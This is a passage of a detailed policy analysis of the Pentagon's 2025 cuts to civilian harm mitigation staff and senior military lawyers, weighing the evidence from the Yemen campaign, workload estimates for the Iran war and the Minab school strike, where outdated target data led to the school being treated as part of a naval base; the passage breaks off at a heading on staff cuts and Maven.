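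Critics of the lawyers' removal mostly predict a change in behavior. Dan Maurer, a retired judge advocate, cites two others in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law* (2025). Charlie Dunlap, once the Air Force's deputy judge advocate general, described a chilling effect on nonpartisan advice to the Pentagon's leaders. Mark Nevitt, now a law professor, warned that the replacements might be "more pliant". Critics also point to the Army's decision to make its law of war training optional, which The Intercept's *Pete Hegseth Is Gutting Pentagon Programs That Reduce Civilian Casualties* reported in 2025.

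### Where that case has gaps

Many of the critics' arguments explain why protecting civilians is worthwhile but don't address whether the checks were weakened. At a House hearing in May 2026, Crow, an Army veteran, said the United States had ultimately lost the support of people in Iraq and Afghanistan. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that he considered this support as necessary to long-term success as lethality. Nine organizations of veterans and military families made related arguments to Hegseth in June 2025. Hegseth could accept these arguments and still maintain that the existing checks are enough.

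A more serious problem is that CENTCOM's civilian harm team was still working when the Yemen campaign began in March 2025. A defense official told The Intercept at the time that the team's status and focus had not changed. Monitors were already reporting civilian deaths, so having the staff in place was evidently not enough to prevent them.

Critics reply that staff can't help if they aren't allowed to. A current defense official told The Intercept in 2026 that the Center had been "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes from that campaign. A defense official also told the outlet that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center. If so, the main problem is the attitude of the department's leaders, and rehiring the staff alone would not fix it.

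Bryant's experience with Adm. Frank Bradley supports the same conclusion. Bryant regarded Bradley, who led the Joint Special Operations Command in 2024 and early 2025, as a model. Bradley supported the three-person civilian harm team in his headquarters, ordered thorough reviews of strikes that had gone wrong, and changed procedures as a result. He later publicly defended a follow-up strike that killed the survivors of an attack on an alleged drug boat. Bryant blames a culture that tolerates more civilian deaths. He may be right, but the case also suggests that good staff and a willing commander offer limited protection against pressure from their superiors.

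The critics also disagree with one another about how much they can know. Current and former officials told ProPublica in March 2026 that the program's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. In a later ProPublica article, current and former program staff said it was impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented deaths in Yemen and Iran. Both statements could be true, because a program can reduce average harm without anyone being able to identify a particular strike it would have stopped. But confidence in such a reduction should come from data, and in 2024 the department refused to set the measures that would have produced any. The officials' near certainty is therefore a judgment based on experience, and some of them lost their jobs in the cuts.

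Congress has had trouble getting even basic facts. In mid-2026, Crow, Warren and eight other Democrats sent Hegseth 20 questions, including a request for the program's current staffing and funding.

### The case that the checks are intact

Hegseth gave his fullest answer to the critics on 30 April 2026, at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, asked why he had made a 90 percent cut to the division that was supposed to help him avoid targeting civilians. He replied that no military works harder to protect civilians, but he did not explain the cut then or later in the hearing. Gillibrand asked again, but her time was up. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, then asked whether the department still had the resources to avoid hitting civilians. "Every resource necessary at every echelon is available, legal, intel, and otherwise," Hegseth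 said. He added that a human is in the loop on decisions and dismissed any suggestion otherwise as an Anthropic talking point.

Supporters of this position argue that the law of war binds every commander, however many staff the department employs. Instruction 3000.17 is still in force, and a person still approves each strike. Commanders were always responsible for whether a strike was lawful, with judge advocates to advise them, and the department still has both. *Department of Defense Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* records the drafters' statement that nothing in the plan implied existing policies or practices were "legally deficient". Supporters conclude that if the military was fighting lawfully before the program existed, it can do so again without it.

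Defenders of the cuts add that the program duplicated other work or got in commanders' way. In February 2025, the Army proposed abolishing the Action Plan and the instruction on the grounds that the program was redundant. According to ProPublica, critics of the program argue that the law and the targeting process already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders slower to adapt an operation. Supporters of Hegseth's looser rules for approving strikes made a similar argument to Stars and Stripes, blaming the approval layers he removed for missed chances to hit adversaries and protect American troops.

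Hegseth defended the removal of the lawyers separately, in a Fox News interview described in Overt Defense's *Hegseth*. He said the services' top lawyers had traditionally chosen one another, and that this let small groups of insulated officers preserve the status quo. He promised to consider a wider range of candidates and select on merit. He said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as "roadblocks".

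On selection, Maurer replies that the services had vetted the removed lawyers, a president had nominated them, and the Senate had confirmed them. Hegseth's complaint about roadblocks also overstates lawyers' power. At his confirmation hearing, he recalled a judge advocate briefing him on rules of engagement that made fighting harder. Judge advocates help draft such rules, so Hegseth was not wrong to see a lawyer's influence in them, but senior commanders decide whether to issue them.

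### Whether the program was redundant

The best evidence for the claim of redundancy comes from CENTCOM. Its own policy on preventing civilian casualties dates from 2016 and its procedure for handling allegations from 2018, years before the Action Plan. In May 2021 the DoD Inspector General found that CENTCOM and its subordinate commands had followed doctrine and their own procedures when choosing and striking targets.

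Three months later the Kabul strike killed ten civilians. The strike shows that having the procedures was not enough, though one strike doesn't prove that they were bad. The same 2021 evaluation found gaps in CENTCOM's records of civilian casualties. These gaps left the command unable to draw proper lessons from the casualties, which is work the program was meant to do.

The claim is less persuasive for the other commands. Most had not carried out strikes recently, had less experienced staff, and had to write much of their own guidance and training. The Center supplied expertise so that each command did not have to maintain its own. Cutting the Center and the command teams together removed the shared experts and the people who would have consulted them.

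CENTCOM itself seems to have wanted some of the lost posts back. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the command had refilled "a handful" of them for the Iran campaign, but did not say whether the new people arrived before the first strikes. Cooper later described the team as one person, so the new people may have been temporary, or he may have left them out.

Several commanders have disputed the complaint that the program burdened them. Votel told Fadel that he thought it was designed to inform commanders, not constrict them. Gen. Bryan Fenton, then head of US Special Operations Command, told the Senate that the Center had "certainly" been an asset. Gen. Dan Caine, whom Trump chose as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote during his confirmation that the combatant commands saw positive impacts. None of these statements, as Hunke and Fadel present them, includes an example of a strike that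 the staff changed.

Delay is still a problem for some targets. If a red team takes a day to review a mobile launcher, the launcher will be gone. A day's delay matters little for a building that has stood for years and will appear in a war plan months before anyone attacks it. Critics of the program would have a stronger case if they limited their objection to delay to fleeting targets.

They also have a point about large wars. When Austin released the plan in 2022, skeptics predicted that it would add bureaucracy and fail in a major conflict, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Plan to Reduce Civilian Harm May Not Work in Future Conflicts*. In the Iran campaign, US forces had used 13,629 munitions by May 2026, and Cooper knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties. Even at full strength, CENTCOM's civilian harm team could not have examined every strike.

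The plan addressed some of this by calling for career tracks and a way to mark relevant skills in personnel records, so that the department could expand the workforce quickly in a large war. But the department was not going to finish either by September 2025, so the skeptics were probably right about the program as it stood when it came to reviewing targets one at a time. Their argument applies less to mapping civilian life before a war, because planners can use one good map for thousands of strikes.

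### What counts as a check

Hegseth told the Senate that nothing necessary was missing, whereas at least one ally has argued for loosening the checks. *Refocus Civilian Harm Mitigation on Fighting Enemy War Crimes*, an essay published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, days after the removals, welcomed them as a way to free troops from overly aggressive legal restrictions. It also urged the administration to eliminate the Action Plan and Instruction 3000.17.

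The claims that troops are freer than before and that every legally required check survives are compatible only if all the protections the department removed went beyond what the law requires. Critics count those extra protections as checks too, so the dispute is partly about what "check" means.

But the legal minimum depends on the staff available. The law of war requires only *feasible* precautions, so a planner who has no analyst to say when a road is empty may lawfully bomb it when it is full. Cutting the analysts therefore reduces what the law requires in practice, without changing its text. A defender of the cuts could answer that other intelligence staff can still supply the information. That depends on whether they have the time and training, which Hegseth's assurance doesn't establish.

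Two weeks after Hegseth gave that assurance, Cooper told Congress that the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Hegseth was talking about avoiding casualties and Cooper about verifying them afterwards, so their statements did not flatly contradict each other. But a command that can't tell which of its strikes went wrong will struggle to avoid repeating its mistakes.

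The surviving rules are also poor evidence of the leadership's commitment, because the Army asked Hegseth to abolish the instruction that defenders cite, and the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center.

Army Secretary Dan Driscoll offered a milder defense at the May 2026 hearing. He acknowledged the department's legal obligations and suggested that some of the disruption came from reorganization rather than an intent to scrap the program. A year earlier, an Army official had described the Center's absorption into other offices as streamlining, according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). Smith told Driscoll that he and others on the committee did not believe the work was just being moved around.

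The staffing counts show no sign that most of the people are doing the same work elsewhere, as they should be if this were mainly a reorganization. Many commands did reassign their staff instead of losing them, so some of the expertise probably remains, though in jobs with other priorities.

### The case that there was less to lose

Different people argue the two parts of this case. Maurer, a retired Army lieutenant colonel who teaches law at Ohio Northern University, argues the part about lawyers. In March 2025, he responded to hopes that military lawyers would block unlawful orders by asking readers to compare two situations at the Army's 82nd Airborne Division.

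In one, the division's commander is considering a mayor's request for soldiers to help build a public park in a nearby city. She asks her staff judge advocate, the senior lawyer in her headquarters, whether this is legal. Junior lawyers who work with the planners review the order before she issues it. Lawyers have real influence here because they can still change the order.

In the other, the commander receives an order from above to run armed patrols with local police, and she doubts that it is lawful. Military law presumes that the order is lawful, and disobeying it is a crime unless it is patently unlawful. Her staff judge advocate represents the Department of Defense, not her, so they have no attorney-client relationship. If the lawyer helps her decide whether to disobey, the lawyer may be aiding a crime.

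When a service member doubts that an order is lawful, the lawyer she asks can properly only pass the question up, from one headquarters' lawyer to the next, until it reaches whoever advises the person who gave the order. If the lawyers along the way agree that the order is lawful, her lawyer returns to reassure her. She can't turn to other military lawyers either. Defense counsel may not advise her until someone has started formal action against her, and the lawyers who help soldiers with wills and divorces have no authority over such matters.

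Maurer concludes that a lawyer can effectively object to an unlawful order only by advising the person who issues it. He adds that current law does not require commanders in the field to have lawyers. The practice of assigning lawyers to them grew out of inquiries into the 1968 My Lai massacre and reforms in the 1980s, and a defense secretary could end it with an administrative directive. He wants Congress to require lawyers at tactical units and to make the Defense Department's Law of War Manual binding.

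Maurer's examples concern the use of troops inside the United States, and his argument applies to some targeting decisions more than others. CENTCOM's staff develop most of their targets themselves, and a judge advocate reviews each one before the commander approves it. This is closer to Maurer's example of the park than to his example of the patrol. Joseph Berger had this kind of role as legal adviser to the Joint Special Operations Command for the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, and Maurer describes the command as relying on such advice. Berger later became the Army's Judge Advocate General, and Hegseth removed him. The limits Maurer describes matter most when the president or the defense secretary orders a strike, or a whole class of strikes, and the commander below has doubts.

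So his argument is weaker support than it may seem for the idea that nothing was lost. Lawyers had no veto, but they could influence draft orders, and those who fear for their careers may do so less. Maurer agrees "unreservedly" that the removals will have a chilling effect, and warns that it could spread to thousands of junior lawyers who already worry that commanders see them as obstacles. He wrote two weeks after the removals, though, so this was a forecast. He also notes that the Law of War Manual, the lawyers' place in joint doctrine and the statutes protecting their independent advice all remained in force, which supports Hegseth's side.

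The other half of the case is that the civilian harm program missed its own deadline and had never put many of its tools into use. The main source for this is the inspector general's May 2026 report. Bryant called the report a "whitewash" that played down the destruction of the program, according to The Intercept. Others have questioned the independence of the inspector general, whom Trump appointed after firing the previous one. But Just Security notes that many of the report's findings match CIVIC's earlier research on how the Biden administration was carrying out the plan. CIVIC wanted the program to succeed, so its research makes it hard to argue that the delays were invented for political reasons.

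The program also faced resistance that more staff might not have overcome. Bryant said every command first responded to reports of harm by denying that it had killed civilians. One former official predicted in 2025 that the effort would be "stillborn".

Defenders of the program reply that it had barely started. Hunke told The Intercept that the cuts came shortly after the Center became fully operational, leaving it "minimal time to show value". According to the Center's own annual report, however, it was on track to become fully operational by the end of 2025. On either account, comparing today's program with the one in February 2025 understates the loss. The war with Iran began five months after the plan's completion date. By then, a program that had kept its staff would have had another year of hiring and practice, though it might still have been behind schedule.

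The loss probably also varied by command. A command that had written a draft policy and conducted no strikes lost little immediate protection. The Joint Special Operations Command had much more to lose, because it had a working team and a commander who acted on the team's findings.

### The disputed questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to civilians is acceptable for the sake of speed. The rest depends on five questions that evidence could answer:

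- **Did civilian harm staff change which targets commanders struck, or how they struck them?** If they rarely did, the cuts mainly harmed investigations after strikes. If they often did, the claim that the program was redundant fails.
- **Could they have prevented the strike on the school in Minab?** Someone would have had to notice the school, and someone with authority over the target would have had to listen.
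- **Do removals at the top change what lawyers in the field tell commanders?** Dunlap, Nevitt and Maurer all predicted some kind of chill. Hegseth expects new leaders to give sound advice without obstructing operations.
- **Have the changes affected weapons legal reviews?** In these reviews, a lawyer determines in writing whether the military can lawfully use a weapon before acquiring or fielding it. The argument over the removals has mostly concerned advice on operations.
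- **Can software replace the staff?** If Maven and newer AI tools can keep track of civilians as well as the analysts did, a smaller staff may be enough. If the tools depend on people to find and correct the data, the cuts weaken the software too.

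## Whether civilian harm staff change which targets are struck

Civilian harm staff never had the power to cancel a strike, so they could affect one only by influencing the people who did. They could dispute what a target was, show where civilians were, suggest a different time or weapon, or bring lessons from earlier mistakes into the next plan. Officials describe staff doing some of this during real operations. But there appears to be no public account of a specific target that a commander spared, or struck differently, because of them.

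The lack of named cases is weak evidence that there were none, because target folders are secret and a strike that a commander cancels leaves no damage for reporters to document. Without named cases, the evidence for the staff's influence is mostly descriptions of their role and testimony from people who worked with them.

### How staff could alter a strike

The clearest sign that such staff worked inside the targeting process comes from Operation Poseidon Archer. The US-led campaign ran from January 2024 to January 2025 against the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen and was attacking ships in the Red Sea. CENTCOM included red team and civilian environment analysts in the campaign's joint targeting process, and later described the arrangement to other commands at one of the Center's classified meetings. The Department of War mentions this in one line of the Center's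 annual report and gives no outcome. The analysts could evidently challenge an identification before a strike, but it is not known whether they ever did so successfully.

Defense One goes slightly further, reporting that in some cases the staff acted as a red team and pushed back on strikes. The article gives no example, and the staff could have pushed back without changing the outcome.

The mistakes that civilian harm staff were supposed to catch are easier to document. In 2015 a US gunship fired for over an hour on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. A military investigation found that human and system errors had led the strike team to mistake the building for a Taliban target, ProPublica reports. A red team that had reviewed only a planned list of targets might have had no chance to intervene. According to the DoD Inspector General, the Action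 Plan treated red teaming as continuous, with a formal review at some points in the targeting cycle, so in principle someone could also have raised a doubt during an attack.

Supplying data on civilians is a less confrontational way to change a strike. If an analyst shows that families have moved into the block beside a depot, the damage estimate goes up, which may force a change of plan. Poseidon Archer is again the main documented case, because civilian environment analysts worked on it alongside the red team. The Center also showed other commands how it had added better civilian data to the shared operational map of one theater. Southern Command sent its civilian harm officer to advise another country's forces on counternarcotics operations in a populated area. None of these accounts includes a decision that changed because of the data.

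There is even less evidence on whether civilian harm staff change the timing of strikes or the munitions used, though these choices can matter a great deal. In March 2025, senior US officials mentioned Tomahawk missiles while discussing strikes on Yemen in a Signal group chat to which they had mistakenly added a journalist. Amnesty International USA warned that Tomahawks carry very large warheads and are likely to harm civilians if fired into densely populated areas, and said it did not know what CENTCOM had done to reduce the harm. An analyst who knew the neighborhood could have argued for a smaller weapon or a time when fewer people were nearby. But weaponeers and planners already make these choices using their own damage estimates, so even someone with the full records might struggle to attribute a change to the civilian harm staff.

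The evidence that civilian harm staff affect targeting is strongest for learning from past mistakes. Adm. Bradley ordered changes after reviewing errant strikes and introduced training at the Joint Special Operations Command on how to build harm prevention and international law into operations against high-value targets, according to Bryant's notes for a December 2025 briefing of Senate aides. ProPublica's description of the notes doesn't include what the changes were, but an order that applies to every later operation could matter more than an objection to a single target.

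In a smaller case, an accident at a US weapons range in Syria in February 2024 killed one child and injured two others. The people who assessed it recommended a fence around the range to keep civilians out, according to the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025). The accident did not involve targeting, but it shows how an assessment can find a cause and propose a remedy.

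Lessons from strikes can take much longer. Africa Command had acknowledged that an airstrike near El Burr, Somalia, in April 2018 killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent it more information, the command reviewed the footage again with new methods, conducted more interviews, and concluded in 2025 that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. By then, most of the people who had planned the strike had probably moved to other jobs. The new methods might still help with later strikes if someone passes them on.

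### The commands' testimony

CENTCOM made the most direct claim that the staff affected targeting. In early 2025, as Hegseth considered how far to cut the program, the command warned in a memo that losing staff would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification and reduced battlespace awareness". In another memo, to Hegseth's top staff, it said the program had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". Defense One reports that Gen. Erik Kurilla, then CENTCOM's commander, and several other senior officers involved in combat operations also appealed to Hegseth to keep the program.

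There are reasons to discount CENTCOM's account. Headquarters rarely say they can do without some of their staff. CENTCOM was also trying to persuade a secretary who had made lethality his priority, and it used his vocabulary. The published excerpts include no count or example of corrected targets, although CENTCOM might have kept those for a more highly classified document.

But commanders also had reasons not to exaggerate. They answer for failed strikes, and a strike on the wrong building leaves the intended target intact. A commander who found that the staff only slowed strikes down could have welcomed Hegseth's offer to remove them. Kurilla was also well placed to judge, because CENTCOM had used these analysts in a real campaign. And some of the praise came before the fight over jobs. Gen. Alexus Grynkewich, now head of European Command, had already called the program a "watershed" development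 in a paper he co-wrote.

The warnings are probably less independent than they look. CENTCOM's memo shares some language with the Joint Staff's request for reconsideration, which is the source of most of the warning in the inspector general's report. One document may repeat wording from the other, or both may be based on the same briefing, so counting them as separate findings would be a mistake.

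The testimony makes it likely that the staff influenced some targeting decisions at CENTCOM. It is much weaker evidence of how often they did, or whether they could have stopped a strike that senior leaders wanted. Kurilla still led CENTCOM that spring, when US forces carried out two of the deadliest strikes for civilians that the Pentagon has acknowledged in modern warfare.

### The 2025 campaign in Yemen

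Both strikes belonged to Operation Rough Rider, which President Trump began against the Houthis on 15 March 2025 and ended in early May. The Pentagon attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to the campaign, all from three airstrikes:

- On 6 April, a strike in Sanaa, the capital, killed five civilians and injured 25.
- On 17 April, a strike on the port of Ras Isa killed 80 and injured 171.
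- On 28 April, a strike near Saada killed 68 and injured 47.

The figures come from the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025. The report's text swaps the numbers of killed and injured for the Saada strike, but the numbers above match its table and totals. The two larger strikes account for 148 of the 153 deaths. The report was the first time the Pentagon had acknowledged killing civilians in the campaign, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year*.

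CENTCOM's assessors relied on US intelligence, imagery and public sources. They did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, because the area was contested. The command decided not to make condolence payments for any of the three strikes. As of 1 February 2026, it was still assessing 15 other incidents that outside organizations had reported, so the official count may rise.

Every outside count is higher. Airwars put civilian deaths at 224, The Guardian reported. The Yemen Data Project, which has tracked airstrikes in the country for a decade, counted at least 238 dead, including 24 children, and 467 injured. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) reported 208 dead and 341 injured. The Yemeni organization's staff visited several of the sites and conducted 59 interviews, so it had direct evidence that CENTCOM did not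 have.

The two deadliest strikes raise different questions about the staff. Ras Isa was a fuel port, and nothing in the Pentagon's account suggests that planners mistook it for something else. The civilians who died were mostly port workers. A red team checking for misidentification might have found nothing wrong. A civilian environment analyst could have estimated how many people would be at work and whether a warning or striking at a different time would have spared them. The commander would still have had to decide that sparing them justified any disadvantage to the operation.

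The strike near Saada looks more like a mistake a red team is meant to catch. The bombs hit warehouses where the Houthi authorities were detaining African migrants. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. airstrikes targeting Houthis killed scores of civilians in Yemen* (2026) quotes Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who advised on the law of war, as saying that Red Cross officials had routinely visited the site and that CENTCOM should have known it was off-limits. If he is right about the visits, a phone call or a search of existing records could have revealed the problem. Public evidence does not show whether the civilian harm team missed this in its review, raised a concern that others dismissed, or never saw the target folder.

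In August 2025, the Center began studying the campaign to draw lessons for future wars in which US forces do not control the air or the flow of information. It interviewed practitioners from CENTCOM and Special Operations Command about how conditions in Yemen had affected their efforts to prevent and assess civilian harm, and distributed a classified report by the end of September. The Department of War's summary doesn't mention interviews with survivors, a review of individual targets or any attempt to measure the effect of the cuts. The study may well help planners in the next such war, but it probably can't be used to determine whether more staff would have saved the people at Ras Isa or Saada.

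### Comparing Yemen with earlier campaigns

The increase in deaths was large by any outside count.

| Source | Earlier period | Civilians killed then | Civilians killed in Rough Rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, in its two annual reports | 2024 | None confirmed, eight reports pending | 153 |
| Mwatana for Human Rights | December 2023 to January 2025 | 5 | 208 |
| Yemen Data Project | January 2024 to January 2025 | 21 | At least 238 |
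| Airwars, in The Guardian | 2002 to 2024 | 258 | 224 |

According to Airwars's analysis, the US killed almost as many civilians in Yemen in 52 days as in the previous 23 years of action there. Too much else changed to attribute the higher rate of deaths to the cuts, which began at about the same time.

According to the Yemen Data Project, US forces carried out 339 strikes in 53 days, more than in the whole year of Poseidon Archer. Finucane estimated that Trump launched two to three times as many strikes as Biden. That would explain some, but not most, of the rise in deaths, which was about elevenfold in the Yemen Data Project's figures.

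Deaths per strike would be a better measure if the sources agreed on what counts as a strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing Mwatana's research, reports 930 American airstrikes between December 2023 and January 2025, nearly three times the Yemen Data Project's total for Rough Rider. One count may include every bomb, while the other may treat several bombs on one site as a single strike. Dividing one organization's death count by another's strike count would give a meaningless rate.

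The targets changed too. Finucane said Trump was willing to bomb more densely populated areas than Biden had been, and the strike on Ras Isa hit a busy civilian workplace. Hegseth had also loosened the rules for approving strikes, and ProPublica reports that the administration broadened the categories of people and places that US forces could target. Each of these changes could have raised deaths per strike even if all the civilian harm staff had stayed.

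CENTCOM's team was still in place when the bombing began. The Department of War describes the reductions across the commands as a gradual process that ended in September 2025. The Yemen Data Project found that the first 48 hours of bombing killed as many civilians as all of Poseidon Archer, but the team's later departure can't have caused those deaths.

The cuts may also have affected the official count of civilian deaths, because assessment cells decide which deaths the Pentagon confirms. With fewer assessors, the Pentagon could confirm fewer deaths even if strikes killed more civilians. The Department of Defense had not confirmed any civilian harm in Yemen in 2024, but CENTCOM was still assessing eight reports, and the next annual report gave no outcome for them. The outside counts are therefore a better basis for comparing the two campaigns, though each has gaps.

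A few very deadly strikes can also dominate any comparison. In one week of March 2017, years before the program began, three US attacks in Syria and Iraq killed roughly 190 people. In Yemen, the Ras Isa and Saada strikes account for about 70 percent of the deaths Mwatana recorded during Rough Rider. Without them, the total would fall from 208 to 60. That is still 12 times Mwatana's figure for the earlier and much longer campaign, so those two strikes don't explain the whole increase.

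The civilian harm program was still growing during Poseidon Archer, so the campaign does not show what a fully working program could do. Just Security criticized the campaign at the time for a gap between policy and practice on reverberating effects, the indirect harm that follows when a strike destroys something like a power supply or a fuel depot. It is encouraging that few people died while the program was in place, but the Biden administration was also choosing fewer and less populated targets.

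### An illustration of the workload

Bombing was much faster in the war with Iran than in Yemen. The following arithmetic illustrates what the cuts could mean at that pace, but it is not a record of what CENTCOM's staff did.

Suppose a command strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Each member of its civilian harm team works one 12-hour shift that day, spends all of it reviewing targets, and shares the list equally with the others. A team of 16, the number CENTCOM asked to keep, would have:

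16 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 11.5 minutes per target

One person, the number CENTCOM had left by the start of the war, would have:

12 × 60 × 60 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 43 seconds per target

Nine people, which CENTCOM called its minimum, would have about 6.5 minutes. Eleven minutes might be enough to compare a recent image with a no-strike list and notice a discrepancy, but it isn't enough to investigate one. Forty-three seconds is too short even for the comparison.

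Staff would review most of an opening night's targets in advance, because most are buildings, runways and other fixed sites that analysts identified long before the war. On the day, they would mainly confirm that nothing important had changed. It is therefore more useful to calculate the time available for preparation. If the same teams had 60 eight-hour working days before the war, 16 people would have about 7.7 hours for each of the 1,000 targets, and one person would have 29 minutes.

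Early vetting makes the absolute numbers much less alarming, but the ratio is still 16 to one. It also creates a different risk, because a target folder checked in November may be wrong by February, and a small team may not have time to go through the list again.

Staff could also concentrate on the hardest cases, since a radar station in the desert needs little attention from a civilian harm analyst. If only 50 of the 1,000 targets were near civilians, one person would have about 14 minutes for each on the day, and 16 people together would have almost four hours. But staff would first have to identify those 50, and they would miss a school that the database lists as part of a military base. Commands find such errors by mapping civilian life beforehand, which also requires staff.

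The calculation leaves out the intelligence analysts, lawyers and planners who also review targets, and it assumes that civilian harm staff spent all their time on this work, although some mainly assessed strikes afterwards. It shows how much less time a smaller team has, but not how many mistakes the extra time would have caught or whether a commander would have acted on them.

Yemen is a counterexample. US forces struck about 800 targets in the first six weeks of Rough Rider, or about 19 a day, according to the Pentagon's count in The Washington Times (2025). On the same assumptions, 16 people would have had ten hours for each target, and even one person would have had 38 minutes, which is long enough to look up whether the Red Cross visits a building.

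## The Minab school strike and what investigators reported

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, and a quick search could have exposed the error behind it. Critics have blamed both the staff cuts and the use of AI. The Pentagon has investigated but has not released its findings, so most explanations of the mistake come from unnamed officials.

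### From naval base to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which were lawful targets. The school building was once part of that base. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, and a fence and separate entrance for the school in 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which summarizes CNN's reporting. In *When Intelligence Fails*, a March 2026 legal analysis in Just Security, Orenstein adds that the watchtowers were removed and the school gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and walls decorated in blue and pink. The New Lines Institute, a think tank, found playground equipment and murals in satellite images from 2018 onward. The school had been visible online for years, and Reuters found it in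 Iranian business listings.

Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers from the base, and others came from local families. All of them were civilians.

Despite these changes, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the commands with intelligence on targets, still labeled the building as part of the base in its records. CENTCOM officers used that data to create the strike coordinates, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), summarizing a New York Times report on the military's preliminary inquiry.

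An intelligence analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an account of a Los Angeles Times report. The analyst used a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, the age of the images can't be the whole explanation. Images from about 2019, the year the analyst spotted the changes, should already have shown the fence, the playground and the murals. Whoever used them later may not have looked closely, or may have trusted the existing label more than the picture.

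### The morning of the strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on a school day. Staff at the Minab school phoned parents to ask them to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (July 2026). State media announced the closure of schools nationwide at 10:15. One father heard the explosions ten minutes after he picked up his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the strike at about 10:45.

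The evidence suggests that the weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships. Munitions experts judged that fragments from the site were consistent with a Tomahawk, and the investigative group Bellingcat located a video of one hitting the base next door. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks.

It is less clear how many missiles hit the school. Orenstein describes three strikes in quick succession and reports that after the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second strike hit. The Associated Press could not verify the number. Amnesty International concluded that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the adjacent compound. The timing matters because a long enough pause between missiles could have given someone a chance to call off the rest.

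A direct hit also makes it unlikely that the missile went astray. Its operators probably aimed at the building, and the mistake was to treat it as a target.

Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to at least 175. Minab's prosecutor gave the lowest figure (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Airwars identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 168. Iranian authorities gave The New York Times the figure of at least 175 in the weeks after the strike. Airwars's range is probably the most reliable, because the group spent months checking the identities of the dead.

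ProPublica reported that President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. In May, Adm. Cooper conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Around the beginning of July, Trump still told reporters, "I don't think it was us."

### An inquiry nobody has published

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had pointed to US responsibility. The military then opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). By July investigators had done much of the work, and CENTCOM was reviewing the result. CENTCOM had also commissioned the investigation, even though its officers had created the target coordinates.

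Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Pressure came from both parties. Sen. Mike Rounds, the Republican whose question had prompted Hegseth's assurance about resources in April, said that Congress had not received enough information.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would be withheld until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, when Newsweek published O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), and appears not to have done so by early December. After the Kabul strike in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a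 month.

Current and former officials have blamed old intelligence, missed warnings, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. These explanations could all be true, but some have much better evidence than others.

### Old intelligence and missed warnings

Old intelligence is the best-supported cause of the mistake. Officials gave this explanation to The New York Times in March, to CNN by July, and to Bloomberg by September. One of CNN's sources said "it was obviously old info" and that officials had known within days how the mistake happened.

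The Los Angeles Times report explains how a wrong entry could go uncorrected for so long. The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In the mid-2010s, some US target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

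This report may not be independent of Bloomberg's reporting. The Decoder says Bloomberg asked the DIA for comment, so the Los Angeles Times may have been carrying a Bloomberg story. The DIA did not directly address the flaws but said its analysts were thorough.

There is also fairly good evidence of earlier warnings. An official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, which matches the 2019 note. The discovery did not spread widely enough among intelligence and military staff, and the people developing targets did not know about the school. A source told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes but the findings never reached the database. This may refer to the same episode as the analyst's note.

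The published details suggest that these warnings never reached anyone in the targeting process, although some headlines described them as ignored. If so, a link between two systems might have saved the school. Better databases would not have helped much if commanders had received a warning and dismissed it.

### The staff cuts and Maven

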